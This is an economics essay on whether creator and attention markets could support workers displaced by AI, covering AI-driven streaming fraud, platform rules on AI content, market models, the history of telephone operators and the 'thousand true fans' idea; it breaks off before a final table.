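Most AI music streams are fraudulent. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fake, usually meaning that software or paid accounts had played the songs to collect royalties. Real people listening to AI music could therefore account for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. In the example above, excluding fake streams would reduce AI's share of listening to new music from a fifth to about 4%.

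Fake streams take money from every musician because a streaming service usually divides a pool of money by share of streams. Suppose the pool is $1 million and people play 100 million songs, so each play earns a cent. A fraudster uploads 10,000 AI songs and has software play each one 200 times, which adds 2 million streams:

| | Total streams | Fraudster gets | Musician with 500,000 streams gets |
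|---|---|---|---|
| No fraud | 100 million | $0 | $5,000 |
| Fraud goes unnoticed | 102 million | $19,608 | $4,902 |
| Service catches 90% of fake streams | 100.2 million | $1,996 | $4,990 |

Streaming fraud costs every musician the same percentage of royalties, so stars lose the most dollars. A fraudster attracts less suspicion by spreading 2 million plays over 10,000 songs than by playing one song 2 million times. People used to have to make those songs, but AI can now produce them almost for free.

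Deezer excludes the fake streams it detects from royalty payments. If it catches nearly all of them, human musicians lose less than 0.5% of the royalty pool to AI songs, even if every real play of an AI song replaces a play of a human song. Undetected fake streams would increase the loss, and nobody knows how many there are.

Impersonation hurts particular artists more than fake streams of unknown AI songs do, because a fan who plays a fake song on a favorite singer's page takes a play from that singer, while the loss from a fake stream is spread across all artists. Tidal has taken down more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of using real artists' names.

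Forecasts are much gloomier than these figures. Wendel cites a study for CISAC, an international body of authors' and composers' societies, which estimates that nearly 25% of creators' revenue is at risk by 2028. Streaming data from 2026 show little sign of a loss on that scale. It could still happen outside streaming, because shops, advertisers and video makers who used to license background music can now generate it. Musicians could lose those sales even if no AI songs appeared on Deezer.

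### Video

Fraud also matters less to people who make long YouTube videos, because they earn ad money from their own videos rather than from a shared pool. An AI video reduces a human creator's ad income only if viewers watch it instead. Shorts are more like music, because their creators share a pool of money according to views. AI Shorts can therefore lower other creators' pay without taking any of their viewers, unless ads shown between the extra videos enlarge the pool enough to make up for it.

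Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found that generative AI reduced the attention creators received, particularly those who did not adopt it, while some adopters used it to cut production costs, according to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026). Chaimanowong does not give the size of the loss, so it is hard to compare with what human novelists lost. Creators usually decide for themselves whether to use AI, and those who do may be more ambitious or better at following trends, so they might have kept their viewers without it.

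Lower costs can matter more to a small creator than lost viewers. Suppose a creator earns $10,000 a year from videos and pays an editor $4,000, leaving $6,000. Competition from AI videos then cuts revenue by 15%. The creator is left with $4,500 after paying the editor, or $7,500 if AI does the editing for $1,000. But the editor loses a client, and may join the displaced workers trying to earn a living on YouTube.

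A field experiment on a video platform, reported in *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024), supports the claim that AI helps weaker creators more. Some video producers got access to AI-written titles. The effect on valid watches, a count of meaningful views, was 1.61% better for low-skilled producers than for high-skilled ones, and the effect on watch time was 1.31% better, probably because the low-skilled producers had been writing titles with little detail. Access to the tool reduced valid watches by 1.4% for practical videos, whose titles were already detailed.

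These effects are small. An extra 1.61% is worth about $81 to someone who earns $5,000 a year from views. The experiment compared people who had the tool with people who did not, so if better titles win viewers from other videos, some of the gain will disappear once everyone has them. Writing titles is also a modest use of AI, so we can learn little from the experiment about what happens when AI makes the whole video.

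### A market with a missing middle

Creators could split into a cheap AI group and an expensive human group, with few people in between. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, describe how. In their model, a buyer's satisfaction from a piece of content is

u = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

Here q is quality, p is the price, θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, and D is the amount of AI content on the market. The last term is the trouble of searching through that content, and β and η set how much it bothers buyers. Buyers face this trouble whether they choose human or AI content, so it does not affect which they prefer, but it makes some of them buy nothing.

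Creators can work by hand or with AI. Producing quality q by hand costs ½γq², where γ sets how expensive quality is, so each extra point of quality costs more than the last. Working with AI costs very little, but quality cannot rise above a cap.

Book covers are a good example. Suppose γ is 0.1, a publisher values each point of quality at $15, and AI can make a cover of quality 65 for $10. Competition among AI users pushes the price of that cover down to $10 as well. Leaving search costs aside, the most the publisher will pay an illustrator is $10 plus $15 for each point above 65:

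| Quality of the illustrator's cover | Cost of the illustrator's time | Most the publisher would pay without AI | Most the publisher will pay with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | $245 | $1,050 | $85 |
| 80 | $320 | $1,200 | $235 |
| 90 | $405 | $1,350 | $385 |
| 95 | $451 | $1,425 | $460 |
| 100 | $500 | $1,500 | $535 |

Only illustrators above about 93 points can still cover their costs. The illustrator at 70 makes a cover five points better than AI's, but has to spend $245 of time on it, and the publisher will pay extra only for those five points. Illustrators like this one can quit or start using AI. Those who use AI all sell covers of the same quality at the same price, so their years of practice no longer earn them anything.

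Which illustrators stay in business depends on how much publishers value quality and how good AI's best covers are. If a publisher valued quality at $30 a point, illustrators with a quality score above about 74 could stay in business, so mid-level illustrators are safer when publishers care more about quality. But if AI's best cover improved from 65 to 70, a publisher who valued quality at $15 a point would pay the best illustrator only $460, less than the $500 it costs to make the cover. Zhang and Zhang capped AI at 65% of human quality based on how good it was in late 2025, and it has improved a lot since then.

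They also simulated how such a market might change over time, with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. Nearly all the human creators left between the 40th and 60th of 200 periods, because their incomes fell faster than they could learn new skills. The number of human creators then recovered to 18% of the original, or about nine, who had mostly moved from technical work toward creative work.

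The 18% is not a forecast, because Zhang and Zhang searched for settings in which some human creators would survive and others would not, and penalized settings in which human creators disappeared quickly. Other settings could have given a much higher or lower number. The simulation shows that a sudden collapse and partial recovery is possible, but finding out whether it is happening requires data on real sales.

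### What the sales data support

The best sales data come from books, and they agree with only part of the model:

- **Cheap AI content brings in new customers.** In a version of the model without changes over time, AI content reaches 35.4% of consumers, while human creators' share falls only from 14.4% to 12.8%. Reimers and Waldfogel's estimates for books also imply some new reading. In music, AI has attracted far fewer customers than the model predicts.
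- **Human creators cut their prices.** The human price falls by 14% in the same version of the model. Human-written novels became more expensive between 2023 and 2025.
- **Human supply collapses.** The number of human-written books stayed stable through 2025.
- **The middle disappears.** Among human novelists, the losses fell mainly on authors who sold well without having a huge hit. These authors are a reasonable candidate for the model's middle, but they have shrunk rather than vanished.
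- **AI stays at the cheap end.** AI novels already compete with successful human authors for places among the best sellers.

A market can also split by subject. In Chaimanowong's model, AI content is as good as human content, but AI users have little control over what they get and AI makes too much of some kinds. A piece of content earns

(1 − γ)(p/q)^α

In this formula, γ is the platform's cut, p is the share of the audience interested in a subject, q is the amount of content about it, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much new content crowds out old. Suppose AI quadruples the number of relaxing piano tracks. If α is 0.5, each track earns half as much as before, and total revenue from relaxing piano doubles. If α is 1, people listen no more than before, and each track earns a quarter as much. Someone who writes songs in Welsh might lose nothing, because AI users have added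 few songs in Welsh.

The book data fit this model fairly well. Revenue per human-written novel fell most in the genres where AI novels did best, and rose in fantasy, which had the least AI competition. A displaced worker's choice of subject may therefore matter as much as skill. Choosing well is hard, though, because AI users can move into a profitable subject faster than a person can learn it.

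Buyers of stock photography readily swap one picture for another, and AI can make thousands of them. Shutterstock, a stock image company, pays its contributors part of what it earns from licensing their pictures to AI developers, as Chaimanowong describes. Contributors' payments depend on how many images they have supplied. This gives photographers some income from the technology that competes with them, but paying by volume also rewards people for uploading large numbers of images, including AI-generated ones if Shutterstock fails to detect them.

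### What platforms do about payment

Platforms' rules could protect human creators by keeping AI content from earning money, but the largest platforms mostly let it earn:

| Service | Payment for AI content | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Disclosing AI use does not affect whether a video can earn money | Disclosure does not limit a video's audience |
| Spotify | Royalties depend on listening, whatever tools made the song | Leaves out spam and, by default, artists whose identity is AI-generated |
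| Deezer | AI songs can earn royalties from real listeners, but fake streams earn nothing | Leaves AI songs out of recommendations and editorial playlists |
| Tidal | None; a full ban starts on December 9, 2026 | Removes all wholly AI-generated songs |

YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-made or heavily altered videos, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026). Cao argues that platforms reward whatever holds people's attention, regardless of how it was made. Disclosed AI videos must still meet YouTube's other requirements for earning money, as all videos must.

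Spotify's payment policy is similar, but the company has become stricter about recommendations. In August 2026 it announced an "AI Persona" badge for artists who do not seem to be real people, and it keeps their music out of recommendations unless a listener follows such artists. Spotify says the badge is about who the artist is, not how the music was made. A real person who generates an album with AI and puts their own face on the cover would not get the badge.

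Spotify's spam filter may catch some of these uploads. The company has removed more than 50 million tracks from its recommendations and deleted more than 75 million, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026). The deletion figure is hard to interpret. Spotify did not say what period it covers, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026), and had already announced more than 75 million deletions in September 2025. Spotify also warns that AI detection has limits and will get harder.

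Deezer tightened its rules in July 2026 and now deletes AI songs that people have used for fake streams or that nobody has played for six months, according to PCWPlus.hu's *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Neither rule reduces what an AI song with real fans earns.

Tidal went furthest by deciding to remove wholly AI-generated songs. It already labelled them and paid no royalties on them, according to Telecompaper's *Tidal bans music track submissions generated entirely by AI*. Giella puts the number of songs it will delete at 29 million, and Resnikoff at roughly 27 million. Songs that musicians made with some help from AI can stay.

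Banning AI songs from a streaming service would raise human musicians' pay only slightly. If AI songs took 3% of the service's royalties, a ban would give everyone else about 3% more, or $155 for a musician who earns $5,000. Tidal's ban should add even less, because the service had already stopped paying for AI songs. The ban will mainly help newcomers by reducing the number of AI songs that listeners come across when searching for new music.

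### Whether labels change what people hear

Many people say they want to avoid AI music. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, and 80% wanted labels on AI music, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. Among those who use streaming services, 41% wanted to filter out fully AI-generated songs, down from 45% in 2025. However, 61% said they would listen to an AI song at least once out of curiosity.

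People's behavior differs from what they say, partly because they cannot tell which songs are AI-generated. About three quarters of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated songs in their playlists. But when Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one. The two figures cover different people, and one song in a large library may rarely be played, but many listeners are clearly mistaken about having none.

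In a blind test in Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of respondents could not tell two AI songs from one human song. Someone guessing at random which song was human would fail only two-thirds of the time. The test may have required respondents to classify every song correctly, or many respondents may have assumed that all three were human.

Labels would help if people knew how to find them and cared enough to act. Cao explains why buyers rarely check for themselves. Checking is worthwhile only if

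g × Δq ≥ c

where g is how reliably a check can identify human work (from 0 to 1), Δq is how much more the human version is worth to the buyer, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a web designer would value a human photograph $8 more than an AI one and can tell them apart half the time. Checking is worth about $4, which pays for only a few minutes of the designer's time. If nobody checks, human and AI photographs sell for the same price, and photographers whose costs are higher than that price stop taking them.

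It makes sense for platforms to label AI songs, because a streaming service can check a song once for millions of listeners, which costs close to nothing per listener. But a label protects a musician's income only if listeners respond to it, and the evidence that they will is weak. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, an AI label lowered a story's ratings but not the time or money people spent on it. Deezer's low share of AI listening doesn't show whether labels work, because the service introduced them while also keeping AI songs out of recommendations.

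Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that hides AI music from a user's search results. The number of people who turn it on will be better evidence than a survey of whether listeners want to avoid AI music, although people who leave it off may not know about it.

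## What a displaced worker would face on entering

The creators in the earnings data already had channels, followers and some practice, while a displaced worker would start without them, at the same time as many other people. The worker's prospects therefore depend less on what creators earn today than on how many others enter and how long the money takes to arrive.

### Why too many people enter

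The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in their 1995 book *The Winner-Take-All Society* that markets with a few huge prizes attract too many contestants. Each new singer who hopes to be a star makes every other singer a little less likely to become one, but has no reason to care about that. Frank compared this effect to pollution in an essay for *The American Prospect*.

Audiences gain very little from the extra contestants. Frank pointed out that the fastest runner in a school of 1,001 students is hardly any faster, on average, than the fastest in a school of 1,000. If the weakest contestants became teachers or engineers instead, the stars would be about as good as before, and there would be more teachers and engineers.

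In *Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market*, Fischbacher and Thöni (2007) tested the argument with a game. Players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market or stay out. One randomly drawn entrant won the whole prize, and the others got nothing. Players who stayed out received 45 points on average.

| Entrants | Prize | Expected payoff per entrant | Added to the prize by the last entrant |
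|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 130 | 65 | 30 |
| 3 | 155 | 51.7 | 25 |
| 4 | 175 | 43.8 | 20 |
| 5 | 190 | 38 | 15 |
| 6 | 200 | 33.3 | 10 |
| 7 | 205 | 29.3 | 5 |

The players as a group would do best with one entrant, because a second adds only 30 points to the prize and gives up 45. But an even chance of winning 130 is worth 65 to the second player, so that player enters, and so does a third. A fourth should stay out, because entering would be worth only 43.8 points, less than the 45 given up.

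In the experiment, an average of 4.1 players entered in groups of seven, and 5.3 in groups of eleven. With five entrants, each could expect 38 points, less than they would have earned by staying out. The winner was random, so the players weren't overestimating their talent, and on average they correctly guessed how many others would enter.

Frank and Cook thought winner-take-all markets were "misleadingly attractive to individuals", and Darden School of Business (2014) lists overconfidence, thrill-seeking and status-seeking among the causes they gave. *Explaining Excess Entry in Winner-Take-All Markets* reports later experiments whose results fit the explanation that people give too much weight to a small chance of a big prize and too little to the likelihood of failure. The experiments found no support for the idea that people enter because they enjoy winning or think they can control the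 draw.

Entry also depends on what people could earn elsewhere. If players earned 30 points for staying out of the game instead of 45, six would have good reason to enter instead of three, and each entrant's expected payoff would fall from 51.7 to 33.3. AI could therefore lower creators' expected income by making office jobs scarcer, even if it made no videos.

Real careers show a similar attraction to long odds. In professional tennis, the top 1% of players win almost half the prize money. In *Career Lotto* (2018), Grove, Jetter and Papps followed 13,447 players from age 13 to 30. They used each teenager's ranking to estimate the range of prize money they might win over a lifetime, then looked at who gave up. Teenagers were more likely to continue if their expected winnings were higher. A small chance of enormous winnings also kept them playing, even after accounting for the average and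 the spread of their possible winnings. Without that small chance, boys would have been 23% less likely to continue and girls 5% less likely.

Sherwin Rosen doubted that people are so reckless. He and Allen Sanderson suggested that regular feedback leads contestants to leave once their chances look poor. Tennis players get results every week, so they should be among the quickest to leave, yet the long odds still attracted them. Creators see their view counts within hours, but luck affects views so much that a run of failures may not convince them to stop. But teenage athletes are an imperfect guide to a 45-year-old accountant, who has more to lose and is probably more cautious.

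### Accepting low pay for a small chance

People can also enter a market like this without making a mistake. *The Economics of Rising Stars* (MacDonald, 1988) describes an occupation in which nobody knows how well a newcomer will do, but early results help predict later ones. Many young people enter and accept far less than they could earn elsewhere in order to find out whether they will succeed. The few who succeed stay and earn a lot, while the others leave.

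Ignoring interest and any dislike of risk, entering is worthwhile if

chance of success × years of success × extra pay per year ≥ years of trying × pay given up per year

Suppose a creator earns $6,000 a year for two years, then has a 5% chance of earning $270,000 a year for eight years and otherwise goes back to ordinary work. Someone who leaves a $50,000 job gives up $44,000 a year, or $88,000 over the two years. Success would bring an extra $220,000 a year, or $1.76 million over eight years. The expected gain is 5% of that, which is also $88,000. The bet breaks even on average, but 95 people in 100 end up $88,000 poorer than if they had kept their jobs.

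A laid-off worker whose best alternative is a $30,000 job in a shop gives up less, so the same bet looks better. But the worker still has to pay rent for two years. Here are the results for several people over ten years, assuming that someone who makes videos only in the evenings still earns $6,000 a year from them but has half the chance of success:

| Plan | Ten-year income if it fails | Average over success and failure | Ten-year income without trying |
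|---|---|---|---|
| Quit a $50,000 job to make videos | $412,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Keep the $50,000 job and make videos in the evenings | $512,000 | $556,000 | $500,000 |
| Laid off: make videos full time for two years | $252,000 | $348,000 | $300,000 |
| Laid off: run out of savings after one year | $276,000 | $276,000 | $300,000 |
| Laid off: take the $30,000 job and make videos in the evenings | $312,000 | $360,000 | $300,000 |

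A laid-off worker who needs $30,000 a year to live on would need $48,000 in savings to make videos full-time for two years. Someone with half that would have to stop after a year, before the videos had time to succeed, and would have lost $24,000. A partner's salary or a family loan could let someone continue, so the people who can afford to keep trying may not be the most talented.

The laid-off worker does best by taking the shop job and making videos in the evenings. This plan has the highest average of the three and leaves the worker better off even if the videos fail. But under this plan the shop employs the worker, and the attention market provides only a side income.

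These odds are also optimistic. Just under 5% of the creators in CreatorIQ's survey earned more than $100,000, but the survey left out people who had already given up. The odds also get worse as more people enter. If twice as many people try and the number of successful creators stays the same, the chance falls to 2.5%, and making videos full-time has no advantage over the shop job even on average.

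In MacDonald's model only the young enter, partly because they have more years to enjoy success. A laid-off worker five years from retirement could hope for only three successful years, and would earn an average of $138,000 from trying, compared with $150,000 from the shop.

### How long it takes, and who lasts

Fortune (2024) reported that people who lost jobs in technology and finance were turning to content creation. It also cited Bank of America's finding that creators' average monthly income had exceeded a typical full-time worker's average weekly income only once in five years, so creators usually averaged less than a quarter of a full-time worker's pay. Many of those creators were probably working part time, and someone who put in a full week might do better.

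A content business takes 26 months, on average, to support one person, according to a survey of more than 1,400 people who earn money from content, reported by MarketingProfs. Among those who did it full time, only 41% said the business supported at least one person. If income rose steadily from nothing to $50,000 a year over those 26 months, a newcomer living on $50,000 a year would need about $54,000 from other sources. The actual wait is probably longer, because the survey missed people who ran out of money and quit.

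In *Who Reaps All the Superchats?*, Zhao, Diep and colleagues (2025) studied the streaming records of 1,923 virtual YouTubers, people who stream live as animated characters and rely heavily on tips and memberships. How long they kept streaming was closely linked to money, and especially to whether they belonged to an agency. The sample came from a fan-edited wiki, which probably leaves out many people who quit before anyone noticed them.

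Streamers at large agencies lasted longer than independents, who lasted longer than those at small agencies. An agency chooses performers, promotes them and takes a share of their income. The two largest, Hololive and Nijisanji, had 262 of the streamers and about 77% of all views. Hololive's streamers drew roughly 55,000 views per hour streamed, compared with about 3,700 for independents. Some of that gap must come from agencies picking people who would have done well anyway. A newcomer who wants the better odds still has to pass an audition, much like a job applicant.

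Most newcomers keep another source of income. LinkedIn says that the number of creators on its site has risen 60% since 2024 and that 83% of them make content alongside a day job (Royle, 2026, *Teachers and graphic designers are clocking off and cashing in as influencers*). LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, says some get brand deals worth hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars, but he gives no typical figure.

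Many of these people post about their jobs. One is a Kraft Heinz researcher who tastes food past its sell-by date, and others explain the week's news in finance or software. Laid-off workers still have expertise, but it goes out of date, and they no longer have new things to film at work.

The picture is very different in the network of #paid, a marketplace where brands hire creators. There, 63% call themselves full-time creators and only 17% have a job outside content, according to Net Influencer. These creators already sell brand deals, so they are a better guide to success than to what a beginner can expect. Brooke Erin Duffy, a professor of communication at Cornell, told Fortune (2024) that many people go full time only after they have seen their work pay off. A laid-off worker would have to go full time before seeing whether the work pays off.

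### Whether the creative industries are hiring

A salaried job at a film studio, magazine or broadcaster would spare the worker from having to find an audience, but these employers are cutting staff. Joseph Politano, who writes an economics newsletter, reports in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) that the United States has lost more than 200,000 jobs in creative industries in four years, about 50,000 of them in the past year. Nearly half of the 200,000 were in film and sound recording, and more than 70,000 were in publishing. Politano says that only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought comparable losses.

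Richard Florida, the urbanist who coined the term "creative class", said he was not sure the numbers were right. But Gioino (2026), in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*, reviewed government data and found that film and sound, broadcasting and publishing had lost about 189,000 jobs, close to Politano's figure. Film and sound recording shrank by 27% between August 2022 and August 2026.

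Politano does not claim to know how many of these jobs AI eliminated. Media companies say little about how they use AI, partly because they fear a public backlash and partly because it could weaken their copyrights. He also names other causes:

- Hollywood companies are merging.
- Studios are moving production abroad.
- Audiences are leaving traditional media for social media creators.
- Newspapers and magazines have been shedding jobs for decades.

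Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. Performing arts and spectator sports gained about 67,000 jobs over the same four years, according to Gioino. But this pattern is weak evidence about AI, because offshoring and the switch from television to YouTube could also produce it. A theater has to stay near its audience, and people who switch to YouTube may still go to concerts. Film and TV production jobs peaked in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and strikes by writers and actors in 2023 caused some of the later fall.

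The shift of audiences to creators could in principle help displaced workers. Payroll statistics leave out the self-employed, so a film editor who loses a job and then makes a living on YouTube counts only as a lost job. But an accountant who starts a channel would compete with that editor and thousands of others who already know how to light, shoot and cut a video, and who need the money just as badly.

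Successful creators also hire editors, thumbnail designers, assistants who handle sponsors' emails, and "clippers" who cut long videos into short ones. These workers don't need an audience of their own to get paid, so this is a more promising route for someone who needs a steady income. But many of them already live in India, the Philippines and Latin America, where they can afford to charge less, according to Digital Trends' *The influencer economy's invisible workers are first in line*.

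AI is also making the work cheaper. Tools such as OpusClip turn a long video into short clips and post them, which leaves the editor to correct the software's captions and cuts. Digital Trends cites a report by the freelancing site Upwork that demand for AI video generation and editing rose 329% in a year, so there is some new work for people who learn the tools. But without the number of jobs, we can't tell how many people the work could support. A creator who earns $10,000 a year cannot hire anyone full time, so most of the jobs depend on the small group of creators who earn the most.

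### Where the telephone operators went

American telephone operators are one of the best-documented examples of what happens to workers when a machine takes over their job. In 1920, operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for American women, and AT&T was the country's largest employer. Over the next 20 years, the company replaced operators with mechanical switches in exchanges serving more than half of the US telephone network.

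AT&T switched to dial telephones one city at a time, so researchers can compare cities that switched early with similar cities that switched late. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, got them in 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses census records to make this comparison and to follow individual women for ten years. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%.

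The switch hurt women who already had the job most. Ten years later, operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than similar women in cities that had not switched. Operators of all ages who still worked ended up in occupations that paid about 5% less on average because of the switch. That figure uses the typical pay in each occupation, so it misses pay cuts within an occupation.

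A 1933 government survey followed 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices and four in factories. Many had spent time unemployed and earned less than before. This was during the Great Depression, when good jobs were hard for anyone to find.

Girls who came of age after the switch did much better, and their employment rate did not fall. Among working women aged 16 to 25, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant jobs rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial jobs by 0.5. Teenagers went mainly into restaurants, which paid less, and women in their early twenties often became secretaries, who earned about as much as operators. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in young women's wages, but their data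 could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

They think employers found new uses for the women who would have been operators, because most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The adjustment went less well in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Depression had weakened demand.

Alex Imas told Patel that something similar could happen with AI, as a slow "drip" in which people move into worse-paid jobs without large numbers becoming unemployed. He considers this one of the worst scenarios politically, because a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would force the government to act, while a drip might not. A laid-off accountant of 45 is like the older operators, and a new graduate is closer to the girls who never got the job.

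Waitresses, secretaries, nurses and tutors can each serve only so many people, so employers who wanted more of their work had to hire more of them, but a creator can gain another thousand viewers without hiring anyone. Secretarial work was the best-paid alternative for would-be operators, and AI can now do much of the typing, scheduling and filing it involved. Today's graduates may therefore have fewer good jobs to fall back on and more reason to try YouTube.

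## Whether small audiences or different payment rules could support more people

The best argument that attention markets could absorb displaced workers is that creators may not need a mass audience, since they can live on a small number of loyal people who pay them directly. A star with ten million viewers is less of a threat to someone who needs only a thousand customers. A related argument is that most creators earn little today because of payment rules, which platforms and governments can change.

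### A thousand true fans

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2008 on his blog, The Technium, that a creator could live on 1,000 true fans, people who buy anything the creator produces. If each fan spends $100 a year, the creator takes in $100,000. If each spends $50, the total is $50,000, the same as 10 million YouTube views bring in at $5 per thousand.

Kelly guessed that a painter might need 500 fans and a video maker 5,000, and that anyone paid through advertising would need many more. He placed these creators somewhere between poverty and stardom.

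Some people do get by on small audiences. Robert Rich, a musician whom Kelly asked about his experience, wrote that he and fellow musician Steve Roach had done so for a long time. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, describes news start-ups that survive on 400 to 5,000 committed supporters.

Kelly then looked for more examples and became less confident. *The Case Against 1000 True Fans* (Kelly, 2008) reports full financial details from seven creators and partial ones from about two dozen. Very few lived entirely on direct sales to fans, and those few sold expensive things such as paintings. Many said finding and looking after fans took a lot of time. The musician and computer scientist Jaron Lanier had searched for musicians who made a living online without first becoming known through record labels or television, and found none. Kelly guessed there might be three but could not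 name them.

Patreon and similar sites have since made it easy to collect monthly payments, but the median creator in the Patreon data earned only $46 to $72 a month.

### What each adult would have to pay

Even if every creator found enough fans, the fans' budgets would limit how many creators they could support. Suppose each creator needs 1,000 people paying $100 a year, and each adult supports 10 creators, spending $1,000 a year. A thousand adults then make 10,000 payments, enough for 10 creators, or 1% of adults. For 10% of adults to be creators, each adult must support 100 of them and pay $10,000 a year.

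In general,

payment per adult = share of adults who are creators × income per creator

This is the earlier equation for creators' average income, with fans' payments as the only source of money. The number of fans cancels out, so a creator with 100 fans paying $1,000 each needs as much money from the adult population as one with 1,000 fans paying $100 each.

| Share of adults who are creators | Creators each adult supports | Each adult pays, if creators make $100,000 | Each adult pays, if creators make $50,000 | Media time per creator |
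|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | $1,000 | $500 | 21 minutes a day |
| 5% | 50 | $5,000 | $2,500 | 4 minutes a day |
| 10% | 100 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 2 minutes a day |

(The last column divides Americans' 3.5 hours of daily media time equally among the creators each adult supports.)

Few people would pay $50 a year to each of a hundred creators whom they watch for two minutes a day. Supporting 1.5 million displaced workers is more plausible, since it would take about $270 a year, or $22 a month, from every American aged 15 or over. But this assumes that everyone pays, including teenagers and people who have lost their jobs, and that the newcomers share the money equally. If only one person in ten paid, each would have to spend $2,700 a year.

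Dave Karpf, in *The Hollow Core of Kevin Kelly's "Thousand True Fans" Theory*, objects that few people can spend $100 a year on each of their hobbies. He expects Kelly's plan to work best for creators who appeal to the rich. He also points out that a self-employed creator pays about 15% in Social Security and Medicare taxes on top of income tax, and has to buy health insurance.

### A hundred fans at $1,000 each

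Li Jin, a start-up investor, thinks creators can manage with even fewer fans. Jin's *1,000 True Fans?* (2020) proposes finding 100 people who each pay $1,000 a year. One seller on the course platform Teachable made $110,000 in a year by teaching 76 artists to sell their work. Another made $141,000 from 61 physiotherapy students.

Jin explains that people who pay this much want results, personal access or someone to hold them to their goals. She describes a comedy podcast that charges $5 a month for extra content and $500 a month for a tier that includes private coaching with the hosts every three months. If 100 customers each expect an hour a month, the creator has to spend about 23 hours a week with them.

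This is a much better prospect for a laid-off accountant, who could teach small business owners to do their own books. But the accountant would then be doing relational work, as a tutor does, and using videos mainly to find clients. Such businesses were also rare when Jin wrote. Of the nearly 500 people who made more than $100,000 on Teachable in 2019, only 25 averaged more than $1,000 per sale.

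### Sales in the long tail

Kelly's plan depends on fans being able to find obscure creators. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, had argued in 2004 that the internet would make this possible. An online shop can stock everything, including albums that sell too few copies for a record shop to make room for them. Anderson used the term "long tail" for the huge number of products that each sell a little, and expected their combined sales to rival those of the hits.

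A long tail can benefit a shop without benefiting the creators whose work it sells. If a shop sells one copy each of 100,000 songs at $1, it takes in $100,000, but no musician gets more than $1 per song. Kelly thought the long tail helped consumers and large websites but put "endless downward pressure on prices" for creators. Karpf thinks Anderson was right about unlimited shelf space but wrong about where the money would go.

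According to Jin's essay for Variant, the top 43,000 artists on Spotify, or 1.4% of the total, received 90% of royalties around 2020 and averaged $22,395 a quarter. The other 98.6% averaged $36 a quarter, or about $425 million a year together. Even if Spotify had divided all of that $425 million into incomes of $50,000, it would have supported only about 8,500 of roughly three million artists.

Sites where customers pay sellers directly are a closer test of Kelly's idea. On Gumroad, where people sell e-books, software and other downloads, 19,480 sellers earned something in September 2020. Of these, 9% made more than $1,000 that month and 1% made more than $10,000. Interpolating between those figures suggests that about 450 sellers, or 2%, made the $4,170 a month that a living income requires. Many of the others probably had other income, but earnings were still concentrated at the top.

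### Superstars inside every niche

The long tail of small audiences might still support more people if it consisted of many separate markets, since a fountain pen reviewer does not compete with MrBeast for the same fans. Julia Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, expects AI to create more of these niches by making it cheap to produce things for small audiences. But she warns that each niche may have its own superstars, because the best fountain pen reviewer does not share their audience with the tenth-best.

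To see how much niches could help, suppose 200,000 people each spend $50 a year on reviews, and 1,000 reviewers share the resulting $10 million. In every niche, the second most popular reviewer earns half as much as the first, the third earns a third as much, and so on:

| Number of niches | Spending in each | Reviewers in each | Top reviewer's income | Reviewers earning $50,000, in all niches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
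| 1 | $10 million | 1,000 | $1.34 million | 26 |
| 10 | $1 million | 100 | $193,000 | 30 |
| 50 | $200,000 | 20 | $55,600 | 50 |
| 100 | $100,000 | 10 | $34,100 | 0 |

Splitting the market into 50 niches almost doubles the number of people who make a living, but with 100 niches nobody does, because each niche is too small to support even its star. If the money could be divided to support as many reviewers as possible, 200 would make a living.

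Data on niches are scarce. Strauss and colleagues sorted Patreon creators into 18 categories and fitted a power law to each. Earnings were most concentrated in animation and podcasts, and relatively even in music, comics and writing. Jin had expected the reverse, with music especially unequal, because people replay their favorite songs but few listen to the same podcast episode twice.

Strauss and colleagues suggest that the most successful musicians and writers may not use Patreon, so the result should be read with care. Their categories are also very broad. "Music" covers both heavy metal and harp lessons, so the data cannot rule out that money is divided fairly evenly within some small niches.

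### Sharing the money or adding to it

In the Variant essay, Jin argues that platforms should deliberately build a middle class of creators, as she thinks American governments did for workers with the New Deal and the GI Bill. Her ten proposals include showing people unfamiliar creators, lending creators money, training them and paying them a basic income. She thinks this would also benefit platforms, because one that depends on a few stars is in trouble if a rival poaches them. The video app Vine declined after its creators found better opportunities elsewhere.

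Some reforms share the existing money more evenly, while others bring in new money, and these have different effects on the number of people who can make a living. Take the earlier estimate of 2.8 million American creators sharing $37 billion. If their incomes follow a pure Pareto distribution with cumulative exponent z (lower means more unequal), the results are:

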